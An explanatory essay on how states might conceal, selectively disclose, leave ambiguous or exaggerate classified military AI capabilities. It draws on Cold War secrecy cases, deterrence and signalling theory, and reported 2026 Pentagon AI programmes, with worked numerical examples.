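# Would states hide, reveal or exaggerate secret AI capabilities?

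## What can be secret about a state's AI, and what can a state do with the secret?

A classified AI capability is one whose existence, performance or use a state officially keeps secret. A government that has one must decide what it wants its rivals to believe about it. Strategists have studied that decision since the early Cold War, when they were concerned with missiles, submarines and code-breaking. Direct evidence about secret AI programmes is scarce, so most analysis of them relies on those older cases, on formal models, and on the little that governments and reporters have made public.

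A state can't deter an attack with a weapon that nobody else knows about. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union makes the mistake of keeping such a weapon secret. It has built a Doomsday Machine, which will destroy all life on earth if the United States ever launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals the machine only after a rogue American general has launched an attack, and Dr Strangelove replies that the whole point of the machine is lost if its owners keep it a secret.

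The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* had no military need to keep their doomsday machine secret, since it would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Many real capabilities need secrecy because they lose much of their advantage once a rival learns of them and can patch its software or quieten its submarines. Revealing a capability is also no use if the rival thinks it is a bluff. When the Soviet ambassador in the film reveals the machine, an American general dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick".

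### Deterrence, private information and four choices

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's conditions for deterrence. The threat must reach the rival clearly, concern something the rival values, and be believed. The rival must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. A wholly secret capability cannot deter, because the rival receives no threat. Lonergan expects that even a state that wants to threaten a rival with AI will find it difficult, because the systems are opaque and their owners have reasons to keep them that way.

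Private information is what one side knows about itself and the other side cannot observe. A state can choose whether to hide, reveal or exaggerate its AI capabilities only because it has such information. If Washington could look up what Beijing's best military model can do, Beijing would have nothing to hide and no reason to boast. In mid-2026 The Cipher Brief reported estimates that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to seven months. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the outlet that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". He offered no evidence of a stronger hidden model.

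Suppose a state has an AI system that finds exploitable flaws in a rival's air-defence software. It has four broad choices.

- Concealment is hiding the capability, or letting others believe it is smaller than it is. The state says nothing about the system and saves the flaws for a war.
- Selective disclosure is revealing some true facts at a chosen time to a chosen audience. An envoy tells the rival's defence ministry that its radars can be blinded, and declines to say how.
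- Ambiguity is neither confirming nor denying. Asked about rumours of the system, the state's spokesman refuses to comment, and the rival has to plan for both possibilities.
- Exaggeration is claiming or staging more than one has. The system works against one model of radar, and the state announces that it works against all of them.

In one conversation about an AI system, a government might conceal the flaw, disclose the effect and exaggerate the reach. So it helps to ask which fact about the system a state is hiding.

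### The separate things a state can classify

AI is a less compact secret than a missile. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares it to electricity, a general-purpose technology that works through other equipment, and she breaks current systems down into algorithms, data and computing power. A state with a military AI programme can therefore choose separately whether to reveal at least five things: that the programme exists, how much computing power it has, which model it uses and what data trained that model, how well the model performs in tests, and which operations it supports. The United States already practises this kind of partial secrecy with the B-21 bomber. The American public knows that the aircraft exists, but, as Green and Long note, most information about it is held in a special access programme, a compartment that only a short list of people may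 enter.

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy shows how a state can disclose that a programme exists while keeping its details secret. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed the strategy on 9 January for the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven projects. Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology firms to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, for battle management and decision support. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth also referred to "special initiatives" in a Classified Annex, which he sent to his commanders separately. Foreign readers can learn from this that further programmes exist, but not what they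 are. The public strategy also reveals little about one of the named projects, Project Grant. It states only that the project will move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", without explaining what that means.

Hegseth said the department would invest substantially in access to computing power, "from datacenters to the edge", and would draw on the hundreds of billions that private firms are spending. He did not specify how much computing power the department would use. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is much easier to hide how much of one a military customer uses and for what. A rival could therefore count the buildings accurately and still know little about the programme.

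The models themselves have been surprisingly public. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy their AI on the department's Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026); Level 7 holds more sensitive material. Hegseth's strategy had already required that vendors be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A rival can therefore buy access to a model closely related to the one the department uses and test it, which it could never do with a stealth bomber. The department seems to have revealed this as a side effect of buying commercially, not as a deliberate signal.

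A plan that surfaced in March 2026 would create military versions of commercial AI models by training them on classified data. Until then, commercial models on classified networks could read secret documents put in front of them but did not learn from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an account that an unnamed defence official gave to MIT Technology Review. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre on classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. Officials would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures. The official is the only source for this account, and the plan is still under discussion.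 If it goes ahead, the military version will become increasingly different from the commercial one, and a rival who tests the commercial model will learn less and less about the secret one.

What outsiders know about operations comes mostly from leaks. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and in the attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Outsiders cannot be certain which model is in use in a given month. The Defense Department fell out with Anthropic early in 2026 over the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and began replacing Claude. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that the work on Maven, the department's main platform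 for sorting intelligence and finding targets, had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Former officials and contractors later told the BBC that Claude had stayed in use until very recently, including in operations related to Iran, and that it was deeply embedded in Maven, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the recent use was in the remaining 10%, outside Maven.

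### Nobody outside knows how well the classified models work

No public record shows how well any classified model performs, which is what a rival would most like to know. The numbers that officials do give are easy to mistake for measures of performance.

In its May announcement the Department of War offered as evidence of success that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, and that in five months they had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. It added that many tasks now took days instead of months. The numbers of prompts and agents measure only use, and a poor tool would also produce large totals if everyone were ordered to try it. The figures are also weak evidence about the secret networks, because Vincent describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool, though under the January strategy it is meant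 to reach every classification level. In a 6 July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the department had pointed only to quantity. She asked what internal testing it does to compare the accuracy of models from different companies, and how it checks the targeting information that AI produces.

The remaining evidence is people's impressions. Michael, who was defending a decision to drop Anthropic, said that people working on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less happy and warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey." The official said that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI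 to an inbox. In November Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. That figure, published in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, comes from the agent's builder and does not cover errors.

The department may well have better numbers than these. Hegseth ordered measures of "mission impact" and monthly progress reports to his deputy. If those include proper tests, then performance is private information, known to the department but not to its rivals. But the department may not know either, and outsiders cannot tell whether test results are secret or do not exist. The White House, for example, has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging the cyber risks of their most powerful models, and does not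 plan to publish the details. A columnist at Semafor argued that people should not take this as the government hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet".

A later development fits the more modest reading. On 27 October Michael ordered an advisory board to study how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, including basic questions such as what buildings vendors need and how they would access customer data. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study starts by 26 November and can last up to twelve months. Officials would have less reason to order the study if they had already settled these questions. But this is an inference about the department's organisation, and it leaves open how good the models are where they already run.

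Officials also keep some information secret out of caution or by mistake, rather than to gain an advantage over rivals. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, complained in a memo of 5 October that outdated procedures were causing "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, and the Air Force has admitted to frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Disclosure can also be unplanned. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", using information obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit by his outlet, The Intercept. A foreign intelligence service that assumes every classification or disclosure is strategic will often be wrong.

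### When states have to declare

So far the state has been free to say nothing, but an agreement with other states can require it to disclose what it has. A declaration is a state's formal statement to other parties of what it holds or does, and a declaration regime is an agreement under which states declare regularly and others review or check what they declare. The baseline is the starting level from which such an agreement calculates limits or cuts, and a false baseline does damage whether it is too low or too high. Suppose a treaty requires every party to cut its stock of advanced AI chips by 30%. A state that owns 100,000 and declares 60,000 destroys 18,000 in front of the inspectors and still has 82,000, where an honest state would have 70,000. A state that owns 60,000 and declares 100,000 gets a ceiling of 70,000, so it can comply while buying 10,000 more. Its overstatement also frightens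 its neighbours, who may then refuse to cut at all. Declarations of how well models perform would be harder to check than chip counts, because inspectors would have to rely on test scores, which depend on how hard the owners tried to get good ones.

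## When does a state gain by revealing a secret capability?

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, gave a rule for choosing between secrecy and disclosure: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." He explained that the Pentagon kept quiet about many items in its budget so that it would still have them if deterrence failed. Green and Long, who quote Work, agree that the trade-off is real. But his rule doesn't help much with a weapon that would be useful for both deterrence and war-fighting, and most of the hard cases involve such weapons.

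Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state's decision to reveal one of those weapons depends on whether it has another way to do the same job, and on whether its rival can and will find a countermeasure.

### Green and Long's argument

Green and Long use the term "clandestine capability" for one that depends on a weakness the rival can repair once it knows about it. In the 2021 *International Security* podcast episode "Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities", Long said that the military value of such a capability "may go to zero" once it is revealed. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers learned which flaws the Americans meant to use, they could fix them.

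A state has a good military reason to hide the capability, but hiding it has a political drawback. A rival that doesn't know about the other side's best weapon will overestimate its own chances, and if both sides hide their best weapons, both may enter a dispute expecting to win. Revealing the capability is difficult too, because an announcement without proof may sound like a bluff, and convincing proof may also show the rival's engineers where to look. *Conceal or Reveal?* reports that most earlier scholars concluded that states have little incentive to signal capabilities of this kind.

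Green and Long think this conclusion is right about war and mostly right about crises, but often wrong about long periods of armed peace. In a major war the state simply uses the capability. In a crisis it can reveal the capability to make the rival back down, but the rival may then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute. Long guessed in the interview that the state would have gained "a couple of years". In peacetime competition, he argued, a state can make its gains last. He didn't explain how, but presumably he meant that a rival that spends ten years' money on the wrong kind of submarine can't get the money back.

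Even in peacetime a state won't reveal everything. It will first consider whether its other tools could do the same job. If it has several ways to find a rival's submarines, it is more likely to reveal one as a signal, because it risks less by talking about it. There is also a second reason, which Green and Long's two variables don't quite cover: a threat backed by several methods is still a threat after the rival has blocked one of them. Whether the rival could copy the capability is a separate problem.

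The state will also consider how the rival is likely to respond. This depends partly on engineering, since programmers can sometimes fix software with a few lines of code, while a shipyard may need years to make a submarine quieter. It also depends on organisation, since a military service that dislikes change may leave a known weakness alone. A state should guard a unique capability that the rival could easily counter as one of its deepest secrets. If a capability is replaceable and the rival would struggle to counter it, the state can reveal it "all day long", as Long put it. When a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter, officials have to estimate whether revealing it would help.

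A small calculation shows what they would be estimating. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a defence ministry has a secret way to jam a rival's air-defence radars. It thinks that the jammer is worth 100 in a war, and that telling the rival about it would bring a deterrent gain of 40. The ministry should reveal the jammer if the deterrent gain exceeds the chance of a countermeasure multiplied by the military value it would lose:

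gain from deterrence > chance of a countermeasure × military value lost

If the rival has a 60% chance of finding a countermeasure, the ministry's expected loss from revealing the jammer is 60. That is more than the 40 it would gain, so it should hide the jammer. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 20 and the ministry should reveal it. Revealing is the better choice whenever the chance is below 40%. A countermeasure also does less damage if the ministry has substitutes for the jammer. If it has decoys that can do 70% of what the jammer does, it would lose 30 instead of 100 when the rival countered the jammer. Even with a 60% chance of a countermeasure, the expected loss would then be 18, so the ministry should reveal the jammer.

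Real officials would have to guess all these numbers. The deterrent gain and the risk of a countermeasure also rise together, since a fuller disclosure is more convincing and more useful to the rival's engineers. That gives officials a reason to look for a partial disclosure. Suppose the ministry shows that the radars go blind but not why, which cuts the deterrent gain from 40 to 25 and the chance of a countermeasure from 60% to 20%. The gain of 25 now exceeds the expected loss of 20, whereas with full disclosure the expected loss exceeded the gain.

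### What happened to four Cold War secrets

CANOPY WING is the clearest case of concealment, but its history is the least certain. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed the programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. American officials did not tell Moscow about it. Green and Long think this was an easy decision, because the programme would have been extremely valuable in a war and the Soviets could probably have repaired the flaws it exploited easily. They add that the Soviets may have repaired the flaws in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If they did, and if East German spies were the reason, the Soviets learned of the programme despite the secrecy, and the United States got neither deterrence nor a lasting weapon.

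In 1983 the Reagan administration made the opposite choice. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the administration released intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. This told the Soviets that Americans could listen to those channels. But the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviets would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption across a large service that was slow to change. The case fits both variables. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the administration wanted to embarrass the Soviet government, and Green and Long only suggest why it was willing to reveal that it could listen.

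American officials used partial disclosure with stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. They let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while misleading them about how. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, a record of what the KGB was trying to collect on Western technology, so the Americans knew what Soviet spies were looking for and could reportedly feed them false details. In 1988 the CIA reported that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long count this as an apparent success. But their account of the deception relies heavily on someone who helped plan it, and the Soviets may have failed for simpler reasons. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) describes a 1985 American intelligence estimate that had already predicted Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least a decade because of poor sensors, slow development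 and the size of the system.

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. It is their most useful case because the United States hid the capability in one period and advertised it in another. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking these submarines. Officials believed that the tracking would give them early warning of a major war, which few other sources could provide, and that the Soviets could counter it fairly easily if they found out. Both variables pointed towards secrecy, and the Navy guarded the secret closely.

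Then a spy ring led by John Walker, inside the US Navy, revealed to the Soviets how exposed their submarines were, though the American public still didn't know. Moscow had been sending the submarines close to the United States, but it now built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines in "bastions", defended waters near home. The Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. The spies were probably not the only cause of the change. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) attributes the new submarines and deployments to the success of Western submarine-hunting and to changes in the American nuclear threat.

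By the 1980s American officials believed the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, however much they knew. Chiefs of naval operations and others began to discuss the capability in public, including in testimony to Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long called the disclosure "fairly effective" in his International Security interview.

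Two sources give reason to be more cautious than Long. The foreword to Cote's history of submarine-hunting dates the arrival of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, in the middle of the campaign to convince Moscow that it couldn't build them. The National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium* says the Soviets solved the problem with straightforward but expensive engineering once they understood why the Americans were succeeding. So the Americans seem to have underestimated the chance of a countermeasure. They might still have gained if the expense hurt the Soviet Union enough, but that is a different benefit from persuading it not to try.

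The contrast between the two periods is also less sharp than it looks. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) found that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. This doesn't refute Green and Long, because announcing a target reveals less than announcing how well one can hit it. But Soviet planners had been hearing about the target, if not the capability, for more than a decade. On balance, the submarine case is good evidence about when officials choose to reveal a capability, since the Americans did change their behaviour as their beliefs changed, but much weaker evidence that they gained by revealing it.

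### If the secret is going to leak

Walker's spy ring also shows a gap in the theory, which doesn't account for a state's ability to protect its secrets. Long said in the interview that he and Green had tried to include this but never found a satisfactory way to do it. The gap probably matters more now that secrets are harder to keep. Mahnken points out that a government now has to hide its programmes from commercial satellites, amateur observers and anyone with a phone camera, as well as from foreign spies.

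A state has more reason to reveal a capability if the secret is likely to leak. In the invented jammer example, the ministry should hide the jammer when the rival has a 60% chance of finding a countermeasure once it knows. But if there is an even chance that the rival will find out anyway, hiding the jammer brings an expected loss of 30, because half the time the secret gets out and the rival starts looking for a countermeasure. Revealing it still brings an expected loss of 60. Revealing therefore adds only 30 to the expected loss and brings a deterrent gain of 40, so the ministry should reveal the jammer. In this example, revealing is better whenever the chance of a leak is above one in three.

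This argument, which officials could use to justify a great many disclosures, assumes that a leak deters nobody. That may be roughly right when a spy steals the secret, because the rival keeps quiet and the owner doesn't know it can use the capability to bargain. But the rival has still learned that its radars are vulnerable, and it may become more careful. If a leak deterred the rival as well as an announcement would, hiding the jammer would already bring an expected deterrent gain of 20. Revealing it would then add 20 in deterrence but 30 in losses, so the ministry should hide it. If a leak deterred half as well, hiding and revealing would be equally good. An expected leak favours disclosure only when the leak would destroy a larger share of the capability's military value than the share of the deterrence it would supply.

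The choice also depends on how long the secret is likely to last. A ministry that expects to keep its secret for eight years could use the jammer in a war during that time, and it may replace the jammer before anyone finds out. A government that discovers the spy can also use him to its advantage. Long noted that a state which knows a rival is reading its files can plant selected truths and falsehoods in them, much as the Americans reportedly did with stealth.

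### Two objections: unpractised weapons and copied ones

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, finds Green and Long's case for selective disclosure compelling but thinks they describe the choice too starkly. He argues that a capability is the ability to do something, and that people in the Pentagon often confuse it with the equipment that does it. A navy can convince its rivals that it can hit ships hundreds of miles away and still keep the missile's technical data secret. This is close to the partial disclosure that Green and Long had already described for stealth, and it has the same difficulty, because a rival may not believe in an ability whose workings it cannot inspect.

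Holmes's point about practice is a stronger argument against secrecy. Crews who never train with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly, and a weapon that hardly anyone has used may not work at all. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French army developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that it had little chance to learn how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. In the jammer example, 100 is therefore too high a value for the hidden weapon. If the operators can't practise with it, it may be worth only 60. With a 60% chance of a countermeasure, the expected loss from revealing it then falls to 36, just below the deterrent gain of 40.

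Holmes also points out that allies, voters and neutral governments, not only generals, form opinions about military strength from what they see, and that these opinions have political effects whether or not they are correct. Drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, he describes Soviet warships that carried their guns, missiles and aerials in plain view on deck, and American ships that kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull. The American ships were superior but looked weaker. Holmes regrets that Green and Long offer no guidance for the present. He asks what the United States should now reveal about its ability to hunt submarines, as China and Russia modernise their fleets and North Korea experiments with a fleet of its own.

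The other objection is that rivals may copy what they learn. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, in a published exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*). Green and Long's two variables miss part of this risk because they measure only how much the owner loses when its capability stops working. A rival that copies the capability can also use it against the owner, or sell it. In the jammer example, with a 20% chance of a countermeasure, disclosure brought a gain of 40 against an expected loss of 20. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that disclosure helps the rival build its own jammer, and that the ministry would then lose another 100. The expected loss rises to 45, which exceeds the gain, so the ministry should keep quiet. Copying is a particular worry when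 the idea is the hard part, because a rival that knows something is possible may be able to start work on it without a stolen blueprint.

### Disclosure as a way to provoke the rival

Green and Long treat a countermeasure as a loss to the state that reveals a capability, but Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington, sees that provoking one can also be the purpose of the disclosure. The state gains if a rival spends heavily to counter something the state can do without. In the jammer example with a 60% chance of a countermeasure, if the rival's spending would be worth 50 to the ministry, the expected benefit rises by 30, to 70. That exceeds the expected loss of 60, so the ministry should now reveal the jammer.

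Mahnken distinguishes between ordinary programmes, classified programmes and selective disclosure. Governments announce ordinary programmes at the start, hide classified ones to delay a rival's response, and use selective disclosure to provoke a response. His classified programmes are a wider group than Green and Long's clandestine capabilities, because a government may classify a weapon that would still work if rivals knew about it. Selective disclosure can also include hints at weapons that don't exist, as in the deception around the Homing Overlay Experiment, an American missile-defence test of the 1980s.

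He proposes that officials use five criteria to decide what to reveal: how important the rival thinks the capability is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival could respond, how much effort that would take, and how quickly their own side could make the next move. Green and Long's variable of responsiveness covers most of the middle three, and he adds the first and last. A state can reveal a weapon more freely if a better one is nearly ready than if it has no ideas for a successor.

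Mahnken's best example of useful provocation is Soviet air defence. The Soviet Union built two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American plans for aircraft that flew very high and very fast. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. It switched its bombers to flying low instead, and the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them.

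Mahnken's account of stealth is more complicated than Green and Long's. The trade press reported American research on it as early as 1975. On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the defense secretary, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He did so partly to protect President Carter, who was facing an election and had cancelled the B-1 bomber, and partly because the programme would soon need more money than officials could easily hide. The first stealth aircraft, the F-117, became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon still didn't show it to the public. In 1986 the next defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, refused to send it on a raid against Libya because he didn't want to reveal it. The department waited until 10 November 1988, just after another election, to unveil the F-117, because the Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with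 the 1980 announcement and wanted to avoid the same charge. Twelve days later the department displayed the B-2 stealth bomber.

The Air Force ranked security above the B-2's performance, schedule and cost, and Mahnken estimates that secrecy added perhaps 10% to 15% to the programme's cost. Members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force released a fact sheet that included the programme's total cost. Budgets, elections and Congress did much to determine what was revealed and when, which doesn't look much like a government calmly comparing a deterrent gain with an expected military loss. Mahnken accepts the general point, observing that managers want to advertise a programme to keep its funding, that security officials are there to keep it hidden, and that only people near the top can weigh publicity against secrecy.

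A shorter version of Mahnken's argument, in War on the Rocks, counts the unveiling of both aircraft as successes against the Soviet Union. As evidence, his monograph says that Soviet spending on air defence grew by 8% annually after the United States deployed the F-117. But the deployment came five years before the unveiling. If the rise began then, the Soviets were reacting to Brown's announcement, press coverage or their spies' reports, and the 1988 ceremonies didn't cause it. Mahnken also warns against repeating the method with China. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, so Washington could afford to spend more on the arms competition than it forced Moscow to spend. China is richer than the Soviet Union was, so a disclosure meant to waste its money would have to cost the United States much less than it cost China.

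A state may also have to show a capability because outsiders cannot otherwise judge it. In *Signals of strength*, Montgomery (2019) criticises the assumption that states mostly disguise their strength, or display it only for prestige or to prove their resolve. He argues that military power is hard to gauge, so a state may need a demonstration to convince rivals and allies that a capability works. The American military did something like this in the exercise Resultant Fury, when a B-52 bomber sank an amphibious ship. Montgomery is concerned with whether others believe in a capability, while Green and Long are concerned mainly with losing it. A demonstration increases the deterrent gain, but it may also make a countermeasure more likely because the rival sees it too.

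### Revealing a weapon in the middle of a crisis

Green and Long doubt that a state gains much by revealing a capability once a crisis has begun. Mahnken agrees, arguing that a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons that brought two states to the edge of war. Jensen and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender who each treat the other's gain as their own loss. Neither knows the other's full strength or how far it is willing to go. War would hurt both, and both would prefer to get what they want without it. In the model, revealing a capability matters because it changes the rival's estimate of who would win.

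The model yields three situations in which a reveal is rational:

- *Reveal to substitute.* The state is much stronger than its rival, and the rival hasn't realised it. Showing the weapon replaces a more dangerous show of force. Jensen and colleagues imagine Beijing doing this to Manila during a standoff in the South China Sea.
- *Reveal to reduce risk.* The two sides are about equal, and one of them is gambling because it believes that it is losing ground. The defender shows a hidden weapon to make the gambler reconsider. The study's example is a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, which the United States answers with a new technology and a smaller force than it would otherwise send.
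- *Reveal to compensate.* A state has fought badly in another war, and its rivals have lowered their estimate of its strength. It shows new weapons to raise the estimate again. On this reasoning Jensen and colleagues expect Russia, after its performance in Ukraine, to show off new weapons more often than the United States.

These situations illustrate the model, but they don't show that a reveal has ever ended a crisis in this way. For a reveal to work, the rival's intelligence services have to notice the weapon, understand it and report it accurately to leaders who are willing to listen. The second situation depends on a leader who is gambling out of desperation, and he seems the least likely to listen. In the third, a state that has just been embarrassed on the battlefield has an obvious motive to boast, so its rivals have good reason to doubt what it shows them.

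Jensen and colleagues disagree with Green and Long partly about how much a delay is worth. Green and Long think revealing a capability in a crisis gains the state a couple of years and uses up the capability. Jensen and colleagues value the delay mainly because the two sides can use it to negotiate. Both can be right, depending on how long the rival needs to respond. If the rival needs a year to redesign its radars, the threat will hold through three weeks of crisis negotiations. If it can patch the flaw over a weekend, the threat may expire before the two sides reach an agreement. Even in the slower case, the state needs a settlement that the rival will still respect after it has fixed the radars.

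## Why claim more than one has, and when is the claim believed?

A defence ministry that has no secret jammer can still announce one. If the rival believes the announcement, the ministry gains deterrence, and it loses nothing if the rival develops a countermeasure, because there is no jammer to defeat. But the rival knows the ministry is tempted to bluff, so a ministry that does have a jammer may struggle to convince anyone.

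*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made this problem central to the study of why wars happen. Fearon starts with the waste of war. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight a war that it has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each side more than that. But if each side feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational governments often can't compare what they know and agree on the odds, because each also wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter future challenges. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

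Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to demand from another without knowing how strong the other is or how much it fears war. Before the demand, the second state can announce anything it likes, but the announcement has no effect. If claims of strength led to smaller demands, every state would claim to be strong, so the claims would contain no information.

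Fearon sees this in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention, because they expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

### How much bluffing can a claim survive?

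A calculation with invented numbers shows when a rival should believe a boast. Suppose a rival thinks it 30% likely that a state has an AI system that can blind its radars. The rival will back down in a dispute if its belief reaches 50%. States that have the system always announce it, and states that lack it announce it with probability b. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the rival's belief after it hears an announcement:

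belief = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b)

Imagine 100 such states, of which 30 have the system and announce it. If a fifth of the other 70 bluff, the rival hears 30 true claims and 14 false ones. Its belief that a claimant has the system rises from 30% to 68%, and it backs down. Bluffing keeps working until about 43% of the states without the system do it, when there are 30 false claims and 30 true ones and the rival's belief is 50%. Above 43%, the rival stands firm against every claimant, including those telling the truth. If all 70 bluff, the rival's belief stays at 30%, which is Fearon's cheap talk result.

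The table gives the largest share of incapable states that can bluff before the rival stops believing the claim. This limit depends on the rival's initial belief, called the prior, and on the threshold at which it backs down.

| Prior belief | Backs down at 40% | Backs down at 50% | Backs down at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 64% | 43% | 18% |
| 50% | all | all | 43% |

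A state can lie more effectively if its rivals already think it is good at the technology in question. A country with no known computer industry would gain little by claiming to have the best military AI in the world. Lying is also more effective when the rival would lose a lot by wrongly dismissing the claim, since a frightened rival needs less convincing before it backs down.

The penalty for getting caught may keep incapable states from bluffing every time, but a harsher penalty doesn't necessarily make them bluff less often. Suppose a bluffer gains 40 when the rival backs down and loses 60 when the rival stands firm and exposes it. Bluffing breaks even if the rival backs down 60% of the time, which is what happens in the stable outcome. There, 43% of incapable states bluff, which puts the rival's belief exactly at its threshold for backing down. If the penalty rises from 60 to 160, just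 as many states bluff, but the rival backs down 80% of the time, because claims become more effective until bluffing is worth the extra risk. This assumes that both sides know the numbers, which real governments don't.

### Signals that a bluffer can't afford

States with a real capability do badly in this outcome, because the rival also stands firm against them four times in ten. They would like to send a signal that bluffers won't copy. A rival believes such a signal, called a costly signal, because a state without the capability or the intention would lose too much by sending it. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass leaders at home if they broke them.

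A signal is believable only if sending it is worse for a bluffer than for a state that has the capability. An expensive parade doesn't meet this condition, because a state could hold one for an AI system that doesn't work. Suppose instead that the state sends aircraft to patrol close to the rival's air defences, with a 20% risk of starting a war. If its AI system can blind the rival's radars, it would lose 20 in a war, so the patrol has an expected loss of 4. If the system can't, the state would lose 300, and the expected loss is 60. If either kind of state could gain at most 40, only the one with the working system will send the aircraft. The rival learns that the state doesn't fear its radars, but not why. Fearon warns that signals of this kind can increase the overall risk of war, because they work by creating a real risk of one.

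A signal also stops working if a bluffer would gain too much from being believed. In the patrol example, a state with no working system would also send its aircraft if it stood to gain 100 instead of 40. Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive government might make almost any ordinary sacrifice to look restrained if it expected to dominate everyone later.

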